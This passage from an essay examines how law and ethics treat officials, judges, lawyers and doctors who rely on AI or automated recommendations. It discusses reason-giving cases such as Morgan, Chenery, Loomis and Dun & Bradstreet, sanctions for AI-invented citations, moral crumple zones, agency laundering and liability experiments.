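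The safeguards for automated decisions include human intervention, so the remedy for an ineffective reviewer is another reviewer. The second reviewer can still help because they hear from the person affected, who may have information that the system lacked. April could point out, for example, that the system had left out two years she spent running a department abroad. However, the remedy works only for people who object, and many applicants will not know that they have grounds to.

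Green proposes that, before adopting a system, agencies be required to produce evidence that the planned oversight works and then submit the plan for public approval. An agency could gather this evidence cheaply by putting 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's queue, making sure none takes effect, and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a clerk with seventy-two seconds per file caught three of them, the agency would know that the clerk missed 94% of such errors. It could then give the clerk more time and repeat the test, or accept that the machine was making the decisions.

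## The legal duty to give reasons

Herbert could pass every test of involvement and still not tell April why she failed, because those tests concern what he did before he signed. Other rules concern the reasons given with a decision. Courts developed most of them for public officials who signed what their staff had prepared, long before anyone used software for this. A private employer like Herbert's seldom has a general duty to explain a rejection, but the judges in these cases dealt with the same problem of people who signed decisions without reasons of their own, or who found some afterwards.

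### "The one who decides must hear"

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the evidence, and an acting secretary had listened to the lawyers' arguments. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

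The statute required a "full hearing", and the US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the agents had not had one if their account was right. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." The government had argued that the power to set fees belonged to the department as a whole, so one official could examine the evidence and another make the findings. Hughes replied that someone who knew nothing of the evidence could then overrule the person who had heard it. Courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume that the official has considered the evidence.

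The Secretary did not have to attend the testimony. Assistants could make inquiries and analyse the evidence, as long as he considered and appraised the evidence that justified his findings. By this standard, a benefits official could use software that sorts a claimant's medical records and marks two that conflict. An official who sees only the words "refuse, 87%" has no evidence to appraise. An AI-written summary is a harder case, because the official can appraise what is in it but can't tell what it leaves out.

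In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court voided the order for lack of a full hearing. The Secretary then set new fees for 1933 to 1937 to settle who should receive more than half a million dollars that a court was holding. When the agents challenged these fees too, their lawyers questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff.

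In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the US Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have been questioned about how he reached his decision. He thought that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that administrators deserved the same respect. As a result, people affected by a decision can rarely ask whether the official considered the evidence, even though the official must do so.

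There are good reasons for this limit. Without it, officials who make thousands of decisions could spend much of their time testifying about them, and people's accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable. But the limit also makes the duty easy to evade if the written record contains no evidence of the evasion.

### Reasons given at the time

Courts can still examine what an agency wrote. In the leading American case, the managers of a water company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the plan. The Commission accepted that they had bought honestly and at a fair price, but refused to let them convert these shares as other shareholders could. It said it was applying principles that courts had already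 set for people in positions of trust.

The US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) rejected that reason, because courts had laid down no such rule for company managers. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better reason, arguing that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that the Commission's long experience justified a strict rule. Frankfurter agreed that the Commission could have relied on its experience, but it had not done so. The Court had to judge its action "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

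Appeal courts treat lower courts differently from agencies, upholding a correct result even when the judge gave the wrong reason for it. Frankfurter explained that an appeal court can supply the right legal reason itself, whereas Congress had given this judgement to the Commission alone. Stack (2007) argues that the rule rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers, because it makes the validity of an agency's action depend on the agency's own justification.

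English courts reached a similar position in *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995). A man who had moved from Greece applied to the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply and refused him as intentionally homeless. A council officer later swore that the real reason was that the family had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons. Lord Justice Hutchison accepted that later evidence could clarify reasons or, in exceptional cases, correct them, such as when someone had left out a word. A 2020 immigration ruling recognises four situations in which authorities may rely on supplementary reasons, the first being when they "elucidate" the original ones.

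UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes this as one side of a bargain. Courts reviewing official decisions seldom hear witnesses, so they usually accept the authority's version of the facts. In return, the courts hold the authority to its formal record and don't accept reasons it later wishes it had given. Frankfurter's two rulings form a similar bargain, in which officials do not have to testify about their reasoning but must stand by the reasons they gave.

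The duty to give reasons protects people less than it seems to, because an authority that loses in court can usually decide again. Justice Black predicted this in his dissent in the water company case. He thought the Commission's purpose was already clear and that the Court was only making it "use more words". The Commission then reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. In the planning case that UK Human Rights Blog discusses, a council had wrongly said that a development complied with its policy. It retook the decision, admitted that the development didn't comply, and approved it for other reasons. A second decision is still worth having if someone reconsiders the case with an open mind, but a court cannot easily ensure that.

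### A contrived reason

The reason given for a decision can be adequate and timely without being the actual reason for it. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the US Supreme Court (2019) found that the evidence supported Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census, and that he had explained it reasonably. But more than 12,000 pages of internal documents produced in the case showed that Ross had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it, and saw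 it as his job to "find the best rationale". Officials approached two other government bodies before Ross contacted the Attorney General, whose department then requested the question. The majority concluded that the stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The printing deadline was close, and the government dropped the question.

Under the majority's approach, officials may take office with firm preferences and may have unstated motives alongside a stated one, and courts may look into their thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, thought even this limited inquiry went too far. The Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere, and he expected political opponents to make such accusations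 routinely. His worry is reasonable, since almost every controversial policy has mixed motives. But if courts ignored sincerity altogether, an agency could decide on any ground it liked and have its staff find an acceptable reason afterwards.

### How much an official must find out

In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its selective grammar schools, which its predecessor had agreed to replace. The council had to choose pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The Secretary of State for Education thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with the earlier scheme.

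*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Lord Diplock asked of that order whether the minister had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so he had not informed himself properly.

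Huq argues that officials who rely on AI have the same duty, and that they should inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. They should ask whether the system suits the decision and how reliable it is, and inquire in more depth the more they rely on it. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source and quality of its key inputs.

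Both of Diplock's questions apply here. Suppose a benefits office must decide whether claimants are fit for work, and its system predicts which of them would lose an appeal. If the office relied on those predictions, it would be asking the wrong question even if they were all correct, because some people with good cases argue them badly and lose. If the system instead predicts fitness for work, the office should find out whether anyone has tested it on people with fluctuating conditions before using it to refuse their claims.

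The duty is not very demanding, though. Authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. English lawyers call this standard *Wednesbury* unreasonableness. Huq cites a 2014 case, brought by people who wanted a say in where Richard III should be reburied, to show that further inquiries can be sensible without being compulsory. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks it is strict enough, because information about a system's reliability becomes essential when an authority relies heavily on that system. Courts may already be requiring more in some fields. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses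 a recent case that suggests a heavier duty of inquiry for some decisions to detain migrants.

An authority could investigate a system once and let hundreds of caseworkers rely on the results. Like Herbert, each caseworker would then have a reason to trust the source but no reason specific to any claimant. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, as in the Westminster housing case. Where a statute does, telling a claimant that the system was carefully tested would be a poor explanation of why he lost his benefit.

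### A prison sentence and a teacher's job

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a shooting, but he denied taking part. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison. He argued that the sentence was unfair because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the scores' accuracy.

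The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but limited the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about its fairness to minority offenders.

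Requiring independent grounds ensures that a judge can give reasons about the case, but the score may still affect the sentence. Suppose the facts of a crime would justify anything from four to seven years, and a judge who would have chosen five chooses six after seeing a high score. The judge can honestly list independent grounds for six years, even though the score added a year. The trial judge in *Loomis* later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. He may have been right, but English judges are suspicious of such after-the-fact explanations when they come from a council.

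Houston's school district could dismiss teachers for low ratings from a program made by the software company SAS. The program rated teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with its predictions, and SAS treated the method as a trade secret. The district did not check the ratings itself, and an expert for the teachers' union who had limited access to the program could not reproduce them. Teachers' ratings depended on one another, so correcting one mistake could have changed everyone else's rating, and the district was unwilling to pay for a new analysis each time.

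In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of an unfair procedure could go to trial, since they had no meaningful way to check their ratings. He reasoned that if a public body cannot dismiss people fairly using a secret calculation, it should stop doing so, and he did not order SAS to reveal its method. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings that nobody could verify.

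The Houston district could cite a number as its reason for each dismissal, but neither the teacher nor the district could tell whether the number was right. Loomis could at least check the answers and criminal record that went into his scores, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Both companies kept their calculations secret, so these differences seem to be the main reason the two cases had different results.

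### What people can ask to be told

European courts have gone further in describing what a person should learn about a calculation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had come out badly. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet said its logic was a trade secret.

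The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to CK's data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so the company could not simply hand over a complicated formula. It might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thought an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the company's interests against CK's.

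The word "actually" is important for systems that write their own explanations. A plausible account would not meet this requirement if it did not describe how the system reached its result, however helpful CK found it. But a company could still choose which true statement to offer about how different data would have changed the result, as April's supplier could by mentioning her experience and not her college.

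This right mainly covers solely automated decisions, so April might lose it if Herbert's involvement was meaningful. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for cases more like hers. It covers decisions, including in recruitment, that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, so it may be some time before anyone can make much use of Article 86.

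Herbert could explain the system's role in a sentence, by admitting that he followed its list without rereading April's file. It is less clear whether the "main elements of the decision" must include reasons about her application. If so, he would need to have such reasons, and Article 86 would require more of him than any of the tests of involvement do. If not, April would at least learn that nobody had considered her application, and could complain about that.

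### Orders that no judge had checked

Some judges have signed reasons that their staff prepared with the help of AI. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed serious errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Wingate's order, which blocked a state law on diversity programmes, named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that a Senate committee chairman published that October, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT on one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity on the other. Both said that the drafts had gone out before their usual checks.

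Staff have drafted judges' opinions for generations, and the 1936 stockyards ruling does not forbid it. A judge who knows the case can read a draft, find that it states their own conclusion, and adopt it. These two judges could not vouch for reasons they had not properly checked, so they were right to withdraw the rulings.

The lawyers caught the errors because they could look up the quotations and knew who their own clients were. If the software had produced accurate quotations and a sensible argument, nobody would have had grounds to ask how closely the judge had read the draft. Better systems will make fewer of the errors that lawyers can catch this way.

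### Juries

A jury can send someone to prison for life without giving any reason. If that is acceptable, requiring reasons from an official who stops a benefit may seem excessive.

The European Court of Human Rights considered whether juries must give reasons in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A jury in Liège had convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a government minister. It gave no reasons beyond its answers to 32 questions from the presiding judge, only four of which concerned Taxquet. The Court held that the right to a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons, but an accused person must still be able to understand the verdict. Precise questions and directions from the judge can make that possible. The Court upheld Taxquet's complaint because the questions about him were brief and identical to those about the other seven defendants, so he could not tell which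 evidence had convinced the jury of his guilt. By then, Belgium had changed its law to require these courts to state the main reasons for a verdict.

Juries also have safeguards that decision support usually lacks. All the jurors hear the evidence and both sides' arguments in the presence of the accused, and they must then persuade one another. So they meet the standard that the Secretary of Agriculture was accused of failing, even though they give no reasons. Juries are therefore no precedent for letting a clerk approve files without reading them or giving reasons.

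The Belgian case suggests a better way to use an opaque system. An office could ask it narrow questions, such as whether the medical evidence covers the last six months and whether that evidence reports difficulty walking, instead of asking whether to refuse the claim. The claimant could then see which answer had counted against them and dispute it, even if nobody could say how the system had reached it.

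### A rationale written after the output

Suppose a system recommends stopping a man's disability benefit and then generates a paragraph of reasons. Whether those reasons would satisfy the rule from the water company case depends on what the official did with them.

If the office generates the paragraph only after the man challenges the refusal, the paragraph is a new justification for an old decision. An American court would disregard it, however good it was. An English court would do the same unless the paragraph merely clarified reasons the office had already given.

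More often, the system will produce the paragraph before the official signs. The agency acts when the official decides, so these reasons arrive in time even if the system generated them after its recommendation. The official may check them against the file, agree with them and refuse the claim because of them. They are then the official's reasons, whatever caused the recommendation, just as a judge can adopt a clerk's draft without knowing why the clerk wrote it that way. A rationale that is unfaithful to the system can therefore be a true account of why the official decided. (The man might still have a separate complaint if the recommendation was discriminatory.)

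But if the official had already accepted the recommendation and attached the paragraph without considering it, the letter to the man would be identical, although its reasons would be as contrived as the one Ross gave for the census question. A court would have great difficulty telling which had happened. It would not normally let the man's lawyer question the official, and the exception for bad faith may not help the man, because a hurried official who trusts the system is not acting in bad faith.

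The software may supply better evidence than the official could. Many systems record when a user opened a file and when they approved the result. At 250 words a minute, a 600-word rationale takes 144 seconds to read, so an official who approved it after 20 seconds had not read it. The benefits clerk, who took 72 seconds, could have read half of a rationale that long, with no time left for the file. The instructions given to the system could also be evidence. If an office had told it to write reasons that would survive an appeal, a judge might well be reminded of the policy director looking for the best rationale. The law is unsettled on how readily courts would treat such material as part of the record.

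Even when a court sets a decision aside, the office can have the system write a better paragraph and then decide again. Black complained in 1943 that the Court was making an agency use more words. Somebody had to write those words then, and might have reconsidered the decision while doing so, whereas an office can now generate the reasons for four thousand refusals in an afternoon.

Offices could restore some of that discipline by having officials record their own view first. An official might write: "The March assessment found he can walk 200 metres. His doctor disagrees but gives no distance." The official could hardly have written this without opening the file, even though it is much shorter than what a language model would produce.

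## Who is blamed when the advice was wrong

A note like that could also protect the official who wrote it. If the refusal turned out to be wrong, the note would show that the official had looked at the evidence. An official without a note may get the blame simply because their name is on the letter.

People deserve blame based on what they knew and controlled, but whether they receive it depends more on what other people can see, whom those people can reach and what the law lets them claim. Machine advice makes a mismatch more likely. The person who used the system may get more blame than they deserve, and the people who chose or built it may get less.

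### The nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes most of the blame for an accident when the system fails. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which needed their readings, handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. The French investigators listed training and the signals from the aircraft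 among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification, which counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so under that standard only the pilot can have failed.

People in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault. After a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, the police said that the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. The driver was at fault, but others probably were too. Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

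Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered nothing. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish thinks crumple zones are most likely just after a well-publicised accident, and notes that the technicians, unlike the pilots, had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. By that reasoning, Herbert is fairly unlikely to be blamed, since bias comes to light slowly and he saw no sign of it. The benefits clerk is more likely to be blamed, having had the chance to open the file.

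### Hiding behind the system

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), describe how a decision-maker can avoid blame. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself, but she appoints a committee she knows will do it for her. When colleagues complain, she says the committee decided.

The head is responsible for the curriculum, but she engages in agency laundering by giving the committee a part in the decision and presenting the committee as neutral. This hides how far she caused the result, so she never has to account for it. If she had appointed the committee because she believed in letting colleagues decide, it would not be agency laundering, even if she could have predicted the outcome.

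Rubel and colleagues think that Houston's school district laundered its agency when it dismissed teachers over secret ratings. The district told the teachers they were ineffective, although the ratings were poor evidence of that. Rubel and colleagues do not think the Wisconsin courts laundered their agency in the case of Eric Loomis, because judges there must give independent grounds for a sentence. They mention that the trial judge may have unknowingly invented his reasons to fit the risk score, in which case his explanation would have hidden the machine's part in the decision rather than his own.

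A company can also launder its agency by claiming that there is a responsibility gap. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot toy without checking whether it can knock over a toddler, and the toy knocks one over. The manufacturer might say that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. But it chose to sell an unpredictable machine for use around small children, and it owes the parents an account of that choice. Responsibility gaps may still occur, but people should look at the earlier decisions before accepting that there is one.

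Herbert's company could launder its responsibility by telling April that neutral software had ranked her. If it then told a regulator that Herbert had made the decision, it would also be using him as a crumple zone to absorb the blame. Herbert does not launder his own responsibility if he truthfully tells April that he followed a recommendation without rereading her file.

### Liable but not in control

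In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) argues that the law often encourages "quasi-automated" systems, in which a person merely rubber-stamps the output. For example, some border police receive the names of passengers whom software has picked out from booking records and social media. Officers may ignore a name, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because each search also tests whether the software is right. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, but Wagner found no rules that would make the developers liable.

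Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Most are unsurprising, such as too little time or training, but one is how much liability the operator carries. The more liability the operator has, the more likely it is that the employer wants someone to carry it. Heavy liability is an unreliable sign by itself, because surgeons carry it and really do make decisions. It is more worrying when the operator also lacks the time or authority to disagree with the machine.

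According to Wagner, the underlying mistake is to assume that either the person or the machine must be at fault. Aviation has a better approach. An EU regulation on reporting accidents and near misses calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff aren't punished for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but can be for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Staff who don't fear punishment have more reason to report mistakes, and their reports show others what to fix. A benefits office could offer the same protection to a clerk who notices that the system has been wrongly refusing people, including some whose refusals the clerk approved.

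### How observers assign blame

When judging an operator, people may make little allowance for how much control the operator had. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 participants. All of them read about a hospital AI system that wrongly classified a patient as low priority, and the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

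In the first experiment, 260 people rated the nurse very similarly whether the nurse had to approve each classification or only supervised the system and could step in. Ratings changed greatly when the nurse had no part in the process, presumably because people then blamed the nurse less and the designers and the board more.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, people held the IT staff and the board modestly more responsible, a difference that accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% in ratings of the board. They did not hold the nurse any less responsible, although a nurse in charge of a badly designed system that nobody properly understands probably deserves less blame than one in charge of a good system.

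Overseers may judge themselves differently. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility differed significantly only from those of people with all six options.

The experiment also showed a conflict between safety and responsibility, because the safest arrangement left the overseer almost nothing to decide. The AI removed only bad options, yet people with two options left made no better decisions than people with six. Decisions improved only when a single option remained. Participants could still refuse to act, but did so less than 2% of the time. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require an overseer when so little is left to decide. If a company kept one anyway, the main benefit to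 the company would be having someone to blame.

### A lawyer's signature

Lawyers often sign text that someone else has prepared, but unlike the overseer with one option, they can usually check it. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had not done so. In a housing case, a barrister had cited five judgments that did not exist. She denied using AI to write the document, but the court concluded that either this was untrue or she had deliberately included false citations. In the other case, a claim for about £90 million against a bank, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done using AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

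The court held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources, even when someone else did it. It referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them.

The duty is this strict because judges can't look up everything themselves. A lawyer's signature lets them rely on a document because someone with the skill to check it has vouched for it. If failing to check were an excuse, judges couldn't rely on the signature. American federal rules treat a signature as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. In 1989, the US Supreme Court described the duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

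The opacity of language models does not excuse these lawyers, because they could have found out that a judgment didn't exist without knowing why the model invented it. They are responsible for failing to check, which was entirely within their control.

Courts have since applied the duty to people who did not use the software themselves. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. Another led the team and had let the documents go out under his name without checking them. That September a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations were invented. It did not make him pay the other side's legal fees, because their lawyers hadn't noticed the invented quotations either.

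These penalties were mostly fair, because the lawyers had the skill and the sources to check. They would be less fair to a trainee whose firm allowed ten minutes for a day's work. The court in *Ayinde* partly anticipated this problem when it said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to prevent such errors, and that judges in future cases would ask whether they had.

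### When a doctor disagrees with the machine

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system usually can't look up who is right. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor who accepts or rejects such a system's advice. American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor gave her either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large. An AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a high score meant a low risk of liability.

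Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and do not use juries in these cases. The table gives the average ratings from both papers and the years in which people took part.

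| What the doctor gave | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

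In 2020, the AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In the later American sample, it raised the rating by only 0.42 points, again for both doses. In Germany, the AI's support made a statistically significant difference to the ratings given by the public only for the standard dose, and to the ratings given by doctors only for the unusual one.

Legal scholars had warned that fear of liability would stop doctors from following unusual advice. These results suggest that rejecting such advice would do little to protect doctors from liability. Rejecting standard advice looks riskier. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because it fell by about two-thirds among Americans in three years and because no participant heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors.

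The design also favours doctors who accept advice. Because the doctor's choice always harmed the patient, the AI was wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and, as Tobia and colleagues point out, right whenever the doctor rejected it. Real courts see a similar selection of cases, because a doctor who overrides bad advice protects the patient and nobody sues. In the earlier calculation about the reviewer and the 90% system, the reviewer was right in 7 of every 34 disagreements. If the reviewer overrode the system in all 34, only the 27 mistaken overrides could end in a complaint, and the complaints would make overriding look worse than it was.

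In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed if the AI had detected it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that missing an abnormality that AI has correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing one without AI.

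Some of this difference is fair, since a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, but that reason is weaker when more of the warnings are false. When participants learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%. Even a good system can have a higher share of false alarms than that. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and a system detects 90% of the bleeds but also flags 5% of the other scans. It will raise 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so a radiologist who dismisses a warning will usually be right.

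Fear of liability gives a doctor a reason not to dismiss an AI's warning. Suppose she thinks a warning has only a 1% chance of being right, and that further tests would do the patient more harm than good. If she dismisses it and turns out to be wrong, most jurors may hold it against her. If she orders needless tests, she is much less likely to be sued. The same fear would lead her to report something suspicious that the AI had not flagged, so it encourages her to raise alarms more than to agree with the AI. In practice, doctors will often act on a system's warnings even if many of them are false alarms.

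How a radiologist uses the AI may also matter. In a 2026 experiment by much the same team, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI. Reading twice took more care, so it deserved some of this leniency. But a hospital could require two hurried readings just to impress a jury. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

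### Paying without being at fault

Some legal rules make someone pay for an injury regardless of who deserves blame. Employers generally have to compensate people injured by their staff's carelessness at work, even if they chose and trained those staff well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes software developers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if nobody was negligent. An injured person must normally prove the defect, but courts can presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

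Such rules compensate people who could never find out whose fault an error was. They can also prevent harm. Suppose a supplier's hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, who lose £1,000 each on average, and a better test for bias would cost £300,000 and halve the number. If the supplier had to compensate everyone wrongly rejected, it would pay £1 million without the test and £800,000 with it, including the cost of the test. It would then have a reason to run the test even if no court would find it negligent for skipping it. If recruiters had to pay the compensation instead, the supplier would save £300,000 by skipping the test, unless its customers insisted on it.

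In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré replied to the objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. He argued that acting is a little like betting. People take credit for good outcomes that were partly luck, so they should also take responsibility for bad ones, provided that they win more often than they lose. This is a good argument for holding a company responsible when it profits from quick decisions, but a bad one for blaming the benefits clerk, who earns the same wage however many files the system gets right.

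Liability without fault can also discourage useful products. The maker of a diagnostic system that saves a hundred patients and injures ten may have to compensate all ten, but receives only the ordinary price for saving the hundred. The maker can also pay without anyone admitting they did something wrong, so the payment can't replace the explanation and apology that Herbert owes April.

The directive would not help April anyway, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination. In Britain she could argue that using the system was indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that puts a group such as Black women at a disadvantage without adequate justification. She would not have to prove that anyone intended it. If her claim succeeded, her company would be liable even if Herbert was blameless.

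### Fault that depends on real control

A proposal from October 2026 would keep liability based on fault but tie fault more closely to control. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spanish and French law. She argues that courts should ask whether the person had a material capacity to control the process and whether they used it, rather than letting a signature settle who is at fault. That capacity consists of access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene.

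This would distinguish between people who seem equally responsible because they both signed. Herbert could have opened April's file and kept her in the running, so a court might find that he had the capacity to at least avoid rejecting her unread, and did not use it. The clerk had seventy-two seconds per file and could not realistically contradict the system.

Silva Urdaneta adds two limits. First, poor oversight makes nobody liable unless it contributed to the harm. Where that is uncertain, a court could compensate the person harmed for a lost chance. If a proper review would have had a 30% chance of stopping a mistake that cost someone €10,000, the award might be €3,000. Second, liability does not pass automatically to the employer or the supplier when the operator lacked control. The court must find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, which in the clerk's case would be whoever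 set the quota.

The proposal matches moral responsibility better than a rule based on signatures, but it is hard for the person harmed to use. A man who has lost his benefit can't easily find out how long the clerk had, what the screen showed or who chose the quota. If the records are poor, he may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault, whereas under a no-fault rule he would at least receive compensation without that proof.

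### Costs and responsibility

Making people liable makes them more morally responsible only if it leads them or their employer to improve what they know or control. The lawyers' duty to check does this, because lawyers are able to read the text and the expected penalty for not reading it gives them a reason to. A just culture also does this, because staff who can report mistakes safely help everyone learn where a system fails. Silva Urdaneta's test would direct blame to people who could have acted differently, but it would not by itself give the clerk more time.

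A contract that made the clerk pay for every wrong refusal would only move the cost to someone who could do almost nothing to reduce it. For the clerk, product liability also only assigns costs, because a payment from the supplier does not change what the clerk knows.

But a rule that only decides who pays can lead an employer to create the conditions under which a clerk can be held responsible. Suppose the benefits office had to pay £2,000 for each wrong refusal, whoever was at fault, and that 1% of the four hundred recommendations the clerk approved each day were wrong refusals. The office would owe £8,000 a day. Giving each file twelve minutes would take nine more clerks, who might cost £1,800 a day at £200 each. They would save more than their wages if they caught one error in four. A clerk who had twelve minutes and still didn't open the file would deserve the man's anger.
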